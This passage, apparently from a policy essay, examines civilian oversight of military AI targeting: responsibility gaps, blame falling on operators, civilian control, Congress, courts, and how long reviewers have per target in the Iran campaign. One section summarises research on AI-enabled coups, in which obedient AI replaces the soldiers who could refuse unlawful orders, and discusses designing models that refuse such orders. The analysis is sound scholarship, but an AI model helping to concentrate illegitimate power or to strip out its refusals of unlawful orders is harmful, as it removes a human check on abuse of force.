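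The doctrine applies more easily if the subordinates are the officers and engineers who use the system. Suppose an officer knows that a warehouse is full of families and approves the strike anyway, citing the software's recommendation. That is a crime, and a superior who knew of it and did nothing could also be guilty. Cases are harder when everyone was somewhat careless and nobody meant harm.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

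The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody may be to blame for what some machines do. He thought a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagined a weapon that learns from experience and picks targets in ways nobody can predict. Its programmers may have warned of its limits, and they don't control what it learns later. The commander who sends it out doesn't control which targets it picks. The machine can't be meaningfully punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

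One reply is that the people who deploy a system accept its risks. A commander who fires an inaccurate rocket towards a town knows that it may miss, and is to blame for taking that chance. Sparrow considered this reply and thought that blaming the commander became less fair as the machine became more autonomous. That seems too generous to the commander. Someone who releases a weapon knowing that he can't predict what it will do can be blamed for that decision, much as a drunk driver can be blamed for choosing to drink.

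Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller developed a different reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They wanted governments to set a standard for how reliable a weapon must be, manufacturers to meet it, and armed forces to use the weapon only in suitable conditions. If all of them did so and the weapon still killed someone wrongly, there might be nobody to blame, just as a well-built bridge can fail without anyone having been negligent. A defence secretary would be an obvious choice to set the standard. But the argument applies only once someone has set it and checked that the weapon meets it where the forces use it.

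These replies mostly close the gap for the decision to deploy, but they don't show that anyone controlled the attack that followed.

### Blame for the person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that people will blame somebody who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish found this pattern in reactions to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

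In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been watching her phone, so there was some reason to blame her. But Uber had designed a job in which a person sat for hours with almost nothing to do, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

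DiNapoli sees a similar danger in talk of a human "in the loop", because it encourages policymakers to "slap a human in", a phrase he takes from the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price.

An operator is much more likely than a secretary to be the crumple zone. The operator's name is on the approval, and military law applies to the operator but not to a civilian secretary. The department that investigates the strike also answers to the secretary. After the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, courts-martial convicted eleven low-ranking soldiers. Rumsfeld told Congress in May 2004 that he took "full responsibility". He offered to resign, but President Bush refused, and he stayed for another two and a half years. The soldiers had committed deliberate crimes, so they weren't a crumple zone in Elish's sense, but the case shows how much the consequences of being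 responsible can differ between the top and bottom of a chain of command.

Sometimes nobody is punished when a strike kills the wrong people. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after staff had followed the wrong car for hours. Commanders recommended that no one be punished, and Secretary Austin accepted their recommendation.

A President could still make a secretary a crumple zone by dismissing them to end questions about an AI programme that the White House had insisted on. But most secretaries have more power than the operators Elish describes to change the system before something goes wrong. It is fair to blame a secretary for giving an officer a minute per target, even if it may be unfair to blame the secretary for that officer's choice.

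### Courts, hearings and resignations

Political answerability doesn't depend on proof of a guilty mind, so it can apply where criminal law can't.

| Route | Who starts it | Must anyone show that the secretary knew? | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | A prosecutor | Usually | Prison |
| Civil suit | Victims | Often, and immunity may block the case anyway | Compensation |
| Hearing | A legislative committee | No | Testimony on the record |
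| Dismissal or resignation | The head of government or the secretary | No | Loss of office |
| Impeachment | The House of Representatives | No fixed rule | Removal and a ban on future office |

Civil suits have done little to hold defence secretaries liable in the United States. Nine Afghans and Iraqis sued Rumsfeld and several officers over torture in US custody, and in 2011 the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case, largely on grounds of immunity. Impeachment is rarer still. Removing an official requires a majority of the House and then two-thirds of the Senate. In 1876 the House impeached Secretary of War William Belknap for taking bribes rather than for a use of force. He resigned just before the House voted, and the Senate acquitted him.

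Germany offers a clearer comparison between the legal and political routes. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein had US aircraft bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz. He relied on an informant who said that only insurgents were present. The bombs killed about a hundred people, many of them civilians. Prosecutors closed the case against Klein because he had believed that no civilians were there. Franz Josef Jung, the defence minister at the time, initially denied that civilians had died. He resigned in November, by then as labour minister, after a newspaper revealed that the defence ministry had withheld information about the victims.

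Jung lost office over how his ministry handled information after the attack, and nobody had to decide whether he could have prevented it. This is common with resignations. They can punish concealment, which gives the next minister a reason to be candid, but they don't reliably show whether the minister was exercising any oversight at the time of the attack.

After an attack, these routes can get compensation for families, remove an official, or lead to a correction before the next strike, but they can't undo the attack. They may also deter carelessness, if officials expect consequences and know which decisions would bring them. But they are slow. Bemba's acquittal came more than 15 years after the crimes. If a system recommends 100 targets a day, a tenth of them wrong, and officers approve them all, about 300 wrongful attacks will take place in the month it takes to arrange a hearing.

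Committees also need evidence. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks describes how government secrecy and the opacity of AI together make national security systems hard for outsiders to check. A committee investigating the warehouse strike would want to know which version of the software was running, how old the images were, who had lowered the threshold for recommending a building, and how long the officer looked at the screen. If nobody recorded this, the secretary can truthfully testify that he doesn't know what went wrong.

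## Democratic authority and the independence of the overseer

Governments can justify the defence secretary's role better by democratic accountability than by legal responsibility. Force is the most dangerous power a state holds, so voters should be able to remove the people who direct it.

### Why a politician should be in charge

American voters can't dismiss a defence secretary, but they can replace the President, who can. Suppose Congress instead gave the job to an engineer with a fixed ten-year term. The engineer would understand AI better than most politicians, but if voters disliked how the armed forces used AI and elected a new President, that President couldn't replace the engineer until the term ended. Voters have less power in a President's second term because the Constitution bars a third, though they can still punish the President's party.

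Scholars who support civilian control of the military disagree about how much detail civilians should handle. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington wanted civilians to decide whom to fight, when, and with what budget and weapons, and officers to decide how. In exchange for this freedom, officers would accept civilian direction. This division is hard to apply to AI because buying the warehouse software looks like a civilian decision, but whoever sets the score at which a building goes on the target list is also deciding how to fight.

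Eliot Cohen rejected Huntington's division in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, and found that they questioned their commanders closely throughout their wars. He called this an "unequal dialogue", because both sides argue freely but the civilian decides. Ben-Gurion had little military experience when he took charge of defence for Palestine's Jewish community, so in spring 1947 he spent weeks questioning commanders about their men, weapons and plans. In Cohen's account, a civilian can start the job without expertise but has to work to acquire it. A defence secretary could do so by questioning the testers of a targeting system in the same way.

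Peter Feaver, another political scientist, defends civilian control by arguing that civilians have "a right to be wrong". In a 2021 article, he and the historian Richard Kohn explained that civilians have authority because voters choose and dismiss politicians, not because politicians are wiser. Officers may argue against a lawful decision they think is mistaken, but they should then carry it out. Otherwise the armed forces would choose which of the voters' decisions to respect.

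An appointee's right to be wrong on military matters comes from the elected leader. In *Celebrating the Civilian's Right to be Wrong on Military Matters*, Liang applied this right to Thomas Modly, the acting Navy secretary who lost his job in 2020 over his handling of a coronavirus outbreak on an aircraft carrier. Liang thought the dismissal may well have been justified but still defended the principle that civilian officials are entitled to make mistakes in managing the military.

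Trump applied the democratic argument to AI in June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which also ordered the update to Directive 3000.09. He wrote that trust in the military rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" running from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the troops. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum describes a chain "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter".

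### Who may decide and who knows enough

The democratic argument shows that the secretary has the right to decide, but not that the secretary knows enough to decide well or that the decision will change what happens. A patient has the right to refuse an operation, even for bad reasons, but a doctor who hides the test results hasn't respected that right.

Feaver and Kohn make a similar point about military advice. In their example, a civilian wants to keep an aircraft carrier and its escorts off a coast indefinitely to support diplomacy. They write that the President shouldn't have to rule on this before hearing how it would affect later naval operations. Officers who hide options or information undermine civilian control. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) likewise argues that leaders need to know the costs, the risks and the likelihood of success before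 they can make value judgments about force.

If a secretary approves the warehouse software after being told that most of the buildings it flags hold no ammunition, they are exercising the right to be wrong. But if nobody told them, they made the mistake without having a real choice.

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2005) argues that civilian control also depends on monitoring. Civilians are like an employer who can't watch every worker, and officers obey partly because they expect civilians to catch and punish disobedience. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that civilians monitor less intrusively when monitoring is harder, which makes it easier for officers to stall unnoticed. AI could make monitoring easier or harder. Software can record every recommendation it makes, but a secretary needs specialists to work out why it made each one.

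NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as the succession of individuals through whom authority, direction and control pass. That definition covers orders going down. Voters can hold officials accountable only if information also comes back up, and Trump asked for less of that. He ordered a governance policy with reporting requirements, and he required agency heads to tell two White House advisers when they make exceptions for companies that break the memorandum's rules. He required no report to Congress. The privacy advocacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that the memorandum has no framework for protecting rights like the Biden-era one it replaced, which prohibited certain uses and required more scrutiny of others.

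Other readers were more favourable. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the memorandum's plans for technical hiring and testing. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz found more continuity with Biden's policy than the rhetoric suggested, and agreed that humans should remain responsible and accountable. He added that such a framework works only if "the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances".

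### Whether a company may limit lawful use

The government uses the democratic argument against companies, such as Anthropic, that limit what the military may do with their models.

One argument for the government's side is that voters can't dismiss a company's chief executive. If a supplier's contract forbids a use of force that Congress has left lawful, a private firm has narrowed a choice that belongs to elected leaders. This firm's limits may look sensible, but another firm might refuse to support an ally's defence because it sells to that ally's enemy. Limits also create practical problems, since a commander who combines tools from ten suppliers would need to know ten sets of rules, and a tool that stops working during an operation could get people killed.

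Trump ordered agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it has safety concerns, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out.

In the company's favour, declining to sell to the government is different from giving it orders. Feaver's principle that civilian leaders have a "right to be wrong" obliges military officers to defer to them, but officers have sworn an oath and can be tried for disobeying. A citizen has no general duty to supply whatever the government may lawfully use. If the country needs to compel a supplier, Congress can set the conditions, as it did in the Defense Production Act.

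Anthropic may also know where its product fails. It said its model wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, much as a crane maker warns about the maximum load. The company also argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. If so, a promise to stay within the law offers less protection than it appears to, especially when the executive interprets the law for itself and in secret.

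Both sides have good replies. The government can say that a crane maker's knowledge supports a duty to warn, and that an informed owner might still exceed the load limit in an emergency. The company can answer that nobody should have to supply a crane for a lift they expect to kill someone. The company's argument is weaker for surveillance, because engineers have no special expertise in how much privacy citizens should have.

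The government would have a stronger complaint about a company's refusal if it worked as a veto, either because only that firm could do the work or because all the capable firms refused together. According to the White House's fact sheet, the department announced agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on classified networks, so one company's refusal deprived the government of a product but left it with other suppliers. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, warns that the government depends on a technology it "cannot replicate".

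Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits on military AI, rather than the company, the executive or the courts. That seems right, because members of Congress answer to voters and a law would bind the defence secretary as well as the company. But Congress hasn't set those limits yet, and until it does, the government is asking companies to trust an executive that both buys the AI and decides what is lawful.

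### The promoter as overseer

The same concern applies inside the department. Even an honest official who has promised to field AI quickly may fail the test of fitting intentions. Someone who believes that delay leads to deaths will naturally want more evidence for stopping a system than for fielding it.

Project Agincourt, which is preparing the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, shows how the roles combine. Hegseth wants to move decisions and money closer to front-line units, and to use exercises "and, when possible, combat" to decide which systems to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The project's leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. In a memo of 30 November, they wrote that the department had approved the command's mission. Vincent quotes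 the mission, which is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed systems and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should have to spend more than the United States.

West and Strasiser also run the department's office for uncrewed systems, which oversees the purchase and fielding of autonomous systems. Military Times reports that this office answers to Deputy Secretary Feinberg, while Vincent reports that West and Strasiser answer directly to Hegseth as they prepare the command. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. So if the office asked for an urgent waiver, the person deciding could also be responsible for the office's success.

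The command could combine more of these functions. The Senate's defence bill includes a similar command with its own budget line and "operational test authority", according to the National Law Review. A command with those powers would help buy autonomous weapons, prepare forces to use them and judge whether they work. Special Operations Command, which already has unusual powers over its own equipment, is a precedent. People who will fight with a weapon have an obvious interest in whether it works, but they have less reason to check whether an otherwise effective weapon hits the wrong people.

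Hegseth has also sought advice from industry. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich will lead a study of future warfare called Project Meridian. The study is supposed to identify gaps in capability and suggest ways to fill them. Its leaders won't approve any weapon, but some of them could profit from its recommendations, and a secretary should remember that when reading their report.

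### When delay counts as a risk

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. It is a useful case because the argument for speed is so good. Small drones can kill troops while officials exchange forms, and these defences mainly attack equipment. The trade publication ExecutiveGov describes its main rules:

- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.
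- Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the department's counter-drone task force.
- If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the secretary's front office.
- Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.
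- Officials should grant interim approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk.

Treating delay as a risk is correct. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault that would kill 20 people, and another month of testing would catch half of such faults. Testing would then save one life on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 20). If an average of two people would die because the system was unavailable that month, the department should field it now. If the chance of a fault were 30 per cent instead, testing would save three lives on average and the department should wait.

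The answer depends on both numbers, but the memorandum's rules give the secretary's office much more information about one of them. An official who refuses must sign an explanation, and one who is slow may have to explain the delay to the secretary's staff. ExecutiveGov mentions no similar requirement for approvals. A reviewer with doubts may therefore find it safer to approve, and the secretary will hear about excessive caution more often than excessive haste.

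Reviewers could also sign a short statement of the risks they accept whenever they approve a system, which would take little effort. Parts of the memorandum would help, since it requires the department to name someone responsible for each approval step and leaves the rules on using counter-drone systems unchanged. Hegseth also wrote that delivering a system isn't a success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely.

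### Why every executive does both

Defenders of the secretary can reply that all executives promote some things and restrain others. A health minister, for example, wants medicines to be both new and safe. Someone has to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from acting, and an official responsible only for safety may forbid too much, because people blame safety officials more readily for accidents than for failing to approve something useful. A defence secretary also suffers politically if a weapon fails. Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun even though he wanted new weapons.

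West and Strasiser make a version of this reply. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that they promised in a letter of 19 October that "evidence will decide outcomes" and that poor systems would be cut. They also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. The evidence they listed was competitions, exercises and performance in combat. These can show that a drone hits its target, but they are less likely to show who was inside a building it hit.

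The reply shows that one person may have to make the final trade-off, but not that the same office should produce the evidence for both sides. Congress has separated promotion from safety regulation before. In 1974, after years of complaints that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, Congress abolished the commission and gave safety to a new regulator. In 1996, after the ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission.

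Copying these reforms exactly would be a mistake, because an independent regulator with the final say over weapons would take a military decision away from elected leaders. The department could instead leave the decision with the secretary and protect the people who test systems and investigate strikes from those whose careers depend on fielding the systems. The cuts to the testing office and civilian-harm staff weakened that protection.

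### Congress after January 2027

The secretary also has to be overseen, and Congress has the most formal power to do so. The new Democratic majorities, which take control on 3 January 2027, will probably use that power more. Democrats won at least 255 House seats in November 2026 and will have at least 55 Senate votes with allied independents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

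Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, says overseeing the department and the administration is the committee Democrats' top priority. He wants more public testimony from senior officials and plans to restore an investigations subcommittee. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that would let the technical under secretary approve autonomous weapons, is in line to chair the Senate committee. The new majorities will also write the defence bills for fiscal 2028.

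The new command's four-star commander needs Senate confirmation, which will give senators an early chance to ask the nominee who will test the command's weapons and whether those testers can report bad results to Congress. West and Strasiser want the department to send Trump its choice by 7 January, four days after the majority changes.

It is less clear whether they could stop the command itself. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. According to the National Law Review, Title 10 lets the President create one and then notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, though some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Space Command precedent makes this second reading look stronger.

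Congress has more control through funding. A temporary funding law, which expires on 11 December, bars the department from starting new programmes that Congress hasn't funded. But changing the law over the President's veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Committees also depend on what the department tells them. The new majority can issue subpoenas, but it has to know which test reports to ask for. In October 2025 Hegseth and Feinberg ordered most of the department's staff to get approval from its legislative affairs office before communicating with Congress. A critical essay in War on the Rocks listed restrictions on transparency as one sign of a wider crisis in civil-military relations.

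### Courts and inspectors general

Courts can examine how a secretary treats a supplier, as the Anthropic cases showed, but they are much less willing to examine an attack. In 1998 the US government used cruise missiles to destroy a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owner said this was a mistake and sued. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case, *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States*, because it considered the justification for the attack a political question that courts should not decide. The families in the warehouse would face the same obstacle.

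The department's inspector general can investigate where courts won't, and has staff who can read classified files, but can't impose penalties. In December 2025 the office concluded that Hegseth, while serving as secretary, had broken department policy by using a personal phone to send details of planned strikes in Yemen.

The Pentagon inspector general's independence has limits. The President can remove an inspector general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The law also lets the defence secretary block some investigations on national security grounds, but requires that Congress be told within 30 days. This is a good safeguard if someone in Congress is willing to act on the notice.

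### Subordinates who refuse

If all these checks fail, an unlawful order still needs someone to carry it out. Ghiotto (2025) argues that the armed forces should be the final check on a President who orders the killing of a rival or a seizure of power. He points out that this check works only if the order is unlawful.

US military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, so a soldier who refuses one takes a serious personal risk. The political risk became clearer in November 2025, after six lawmakers who were veterans released a video about the duty to refuse illegal orders. Trump called the video sedition and threatened arrests and trials, according to Fair Observer's *Who's Responsible When a Military Order Is Illegal?* (2025).

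Parsons (2025), in *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too*, argues that soldiers should sometimes refuse an order even when it isn't obviously illegal. His example is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to seize the National Assembly. Prosecutors say he ordered them to break in and open fire if necessary. The declaration turned out to be legally defective, but ordinary soldiers had no time to check. Some special forces troops withdrew anyway, and some bowed to the legislators in apology. Parsons thinks they were right, because the order would have turned the army against the democratic system it serves. He wants soldiers in such cases to refuse passively and accept punishment.

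Kori Schake and Jason Smith criticised his position in two Lawfare replies. One argued that courts and legislatures should restrain the executive, and that soldiers themselves endanger democracy when they settle disputes between elected leaders. The other added that officers lack the training and the institutional role to decide constitutional questions. Maurer (2025), in *Civil Rights, Civilian Supremacy, and a National Security Commitment “Most Severely Tested”*, finds that neither military law nor the usual theories give a commander much guidance when an apparently lawful order threatens civil liberties at home. Nohle (2026), in *Reforming Military Obedience*, wants reforms that would make soldiers a stronger check on abuses of war powers.

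Feaver's claim that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong is compatible with a narrow duty to refuse orders, because the right covers unwise orders but not criminal ones. A duty this narrow also limits what refusal can contribute to oversight. An order to use targeting software with a high error rate usually isn't patently illegal in the way an order to shoot prisoners is. An officer who dislikes it can object and perhaps resign, but will otherwise probably have to obey.

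### If software replaces the people who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this last check. Their concern, which Davidson also discussed in Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, is that people could use AI to seize power. The part of their argument that bears on the armed forces runs as follows:

1. A leader who wants to use force unlawfully has so far needed many people to help.
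2. Those people can refuse, delay or warn others.
3. AI systems that do their work and obey the leader would make their help unnecessary.
4. The leader could then succeed with the support of very few people.

The more people who have to take part, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. If 500 people are needed and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is over 99 per cent. With five people it is about 5 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the protection that large numbers give, because soldiers watch one another, so refusals and obedience both spread, and a commander can often replace one person who refuses.

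The first two steps fit South Korea, where soldiers' reluctance helped legislators meet and vote against martial law. This human check is worth keeping, but it was never dependable, because people have often obeyed terrible orders. At My Lai in 1968, US soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. Very few people intervened, which is why the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson is famous for doing so.

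The third step isn't true of today's armed forces. People still maintain, load, launch and supply uncrewed weapons, and any of them could refuse. But a leader wouldn't have to replace everyone. In Seoul, the soldiers facing the legislators could see best what they were being asked to do. If machines had taken their place, a technician at a distant base might have launched them without knowing their task. The US Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous weapons and combat vehicles by fiscal 2028, the National Law Review reports, so the number of people in the position of those soldiers may fall long before AI can run an army.

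Engineers could also design military AI to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want it to follow the law rather than simply obey whoever is in charge. A system that reliably refused to fire on a parliament would be a better check than a frightened conscript. But it would have to recognise a parliament, and also recognise an unlawful order, which trained lawyers find hard. Whoever controlled its updates could also remove the refusal.

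In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit majority treated a model's trained refusals as a possible danger to operations. That concern applies when a model refuses lawful orders, but a model that refuses unlawful ones is doing what the law requires of soldiers. NSPM-11 requires AI to operate in accordance with the law, so the department could itself specify that models refuse unlawful orders and publish the principle behind those refusals. It would also need to prevent any one official from removing them, for example by requiring approval from several people and notice to Congress.

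A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. That might deter a careful leader, but it gives everyone else little protection, since a reckless leader could still try and lose control of the AI too.

Obedient software would solve the problem that worries Feaver, because it wouldn't delay orders or leak to the press. The defence secretary's orders would reach the battlefield more faithfully than they ever have, so by the tracking condition the secretary would have more control over the use of force. But fewer people would be in a position to notice that an order was criminal and refuse to carry it out.

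## Five decisions tested against the conditions for oversight

When a real secretary makes a bad decision, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies with the office or the person. An imagined secretary makes it easier to separate the two. Suppose she is a former legislator with no technical training, whom the president appointed and can dismiss at any time. She reads her briefings, wants to avoid killing the wrong people and has made no promises about how soon new weapons will arrive. Her testers, intelligence officers and lawyers give her bad news without fearing for their jobs. She makes five decisions:

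- She approves for fielding a circling munition that finds and attacks air-defence radars by itself.
- She sets the rules of engagement for an air campaign in which software recommends 1,000 targets a day and officers approve them.
- She has an hour to approve or refuse a strike on the warehouse, which the software has labelled an ammunition store.
- She authorises uncrewed boats to attack enemy speedboats without further approval, within a 20-kilometre square of sea, for six hours.
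- She orders a language model that summarises intercepted messages to start ranking buildings as targets, although her testers advise against it.

Normally in the United States, other officials would approve the munition and commanders would authorise the boats, but a secretary could reserve either decision for herself. The table applies the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues.

| Decision | Power to change the outcome | Access to relevant knowledge | Capacity to attend and decide | Fitting intentions | Verdict |
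|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field the munition | Yes | Yes, from tests | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Set the rules of engagement | Yes | Only if she knows how long officers have per target | Yes | Yes | Pass if the rules leave time for review |
| Approve the warehouse strike | Yes | No, only the software's label | Yes | Yes | Fail unless someone takes a fresh look |
| Authorise the boats | Mostly at the start | Yes at first, less every hour | Yes | Yes | Fail unless a commander can watch and recall them |
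| Give the model a new role | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Fail unless testers have measured the risk |

### Fielding the munition

In 300 trials, the munition attacked a civilian air-traffic radar three times, always near an airport. The secretary's testers explain that after so few trials the true rate could be nearly 3 per cent. She can't say why the munition confuses the two kinds of radar, but she knows when it does and has forbidden its use within 50 kilometres of an airport, which is enough for this decision.

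The munition may stay in service for 20 years, under commanders who have never seen the test report. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires combatant commanders to use such weapons consistently with their testing and approval, and requires the operational testing director to set standards for collecting data after fielding. Rules like these should keep her ban in force after she leaves office and let her successors find out whether it was broad enough. But she still hasn't overseen any particular attack, so someone else will have to notice when a military radar stands beside a hospital.

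### How long a person has for each target

The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in June 2026 that the department's new AI agents would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reports. Whether that is possible depends partly on how many decisions there are. If there are too many, people may not have time to follow the secretary's rules of engagement, however carefully they are written.

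One person reviewing all 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, without sleeping or eating, would have 86 seconds for each. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 83 hours. If staff referred only one target in twenty and the reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the 50 referrals would take 8 hours 20 minutes. Donald Rumsfeld reviewed about 50 strikes for the whole 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Extra time is useful only if it helps the reviewer catch mistakes. In the next table, which is also illustrative, 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong.

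| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations that remain |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviews anything | 100 |
| A reviewer sees all 1,000 and catches a fifth of the errors | 80 |
| A reviewer sees 50 chosen at random and catches every error among them | About 95 |
| A reviewer sees the 50 most doubtful, half of them wrong, and catches every error among them | 75 |
| Reviewers see all 1,000 and catch half of the errors | 50 |
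| Engineers first halve the software's errors, then a reviewer catches a fifth | 40 |

Carefully reviewing 50 random targets would catch very few errors, because only about five of the 50 would be wrong. Sterz and colleagues suggest that preselecting which outputs a person reviews can improve what that person knows, but this works only if the selection finds the doubtful cases. In this example, halving the software's errors helps as much as having reviewers check all 1,000 targets and catch half of the errors. A secretary can insist on better software without reviewing any targets.

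### The first day of the Iran war

The figure of 1,000 targets is realistic. US forces began attacking Iran early on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day, according to military statements collected by Defense One (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same figure for the joint US-Israeli attack, so the count may include Israeli strikes.

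US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that ran the campaign, reported that the total had passed 11,000 by 28 March (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days*, 2026) and 13,000 by 6 April (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). The later total averages about 340 a day over 38 days. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. At 340 a day, one reviewer working around the clock would have a little over four minutes per target. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer would be back to about 85 seconds.

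Many people shared the work of judging the first day's targets, and they had started long before, so the average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Reviewing 1,000 targets for five minutes each would take less than half an hour a day over six months. A diligent secretary could therefore read a short summary of every target in a planned opening attack, but she couldn't keep this up once staff were finding hundreds of new targets a day.

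Long preparation is also risky because evidence gets old. The strike on the girls' school in Minab came on the first day. O'Connor says it killed 156 civilians, including the 120 children, and cites media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings when he wrote in late November. If planners had prepared that target in advance, they may have had plenty of time to check it but failed to do so.

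### Rules that leave time for review

The secretary can't review every target in a campaign, but she can decide how many people review them and how quickly the list grows. In exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*. A force that needs so many fewer people to find targets could assign some of those it frees up to check the results.

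Suppose the secretary requires two officers to review each target separately, for 15 minutes each. Sixty officers working one ten-hour shift each could review 1,000 targets, with some time to spare. Twenty officers could review only 400, so she should either add officers or cap the list at 400. Sterz and colleagues mention the same remedy on a smaller scale, where an overseer can slow down a system's output.

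Going slower would let some rocket launchers escape and fire again. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, cites a general who credited AI with cutting the time needed to send threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That plainly makes crews safer. But a cap on recommended targets needn't delay warnings to pilots, and the secretary could exempt launchers that are about to fire.

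She might also ask whether the campaign needs 1,000 targets a day. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. He also called operators' review time "exceedingly small". Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. In his experience, militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The secretary's rules could require such features and a check after each strike. She meets the conditions for oversight if her rules provide the time and people to carry them out, and her advisers can work out how much of each is needed.

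### One strike and one source

The secretary has a whole hour to decide on the warehouse, so workload isn't the problem. She sees pictures of lorries and crates, and a label reading "ammunition store". She asks when the pictures were taken, but the software doesn't show dates and nobody in the room knows. An intelligence officer says he is confident in the target, but when she asks why, he points to the same pictures.

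His opinion adds almost nothing, because it isn't independent of the software's output. This may be a common difficulty. Brennan describes AI systems in the Iran war as combining hundreds of intelligence sources into targeting recommendations. That can make a recommendation better than any analyst's guess, and *Don't blame me* notes that decision support can increase what an overseer knows. But combining so many sources makes it harder to find one that the software hasn't already used.

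The secretary can order a drone to look at the building, which arguably gives her access to the knowledge she needs, but this helps only if she gives the order. If she does, she sees washing on the roof and refuses the strike, and she has overseen it well. If she instead approves the strike because the label looks convincing, she has only added a signature. Her approval would look more careful than an officer's because she had an hour rather than 86 seconds, but both would know the same thing about the building.

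### Six hours at sea

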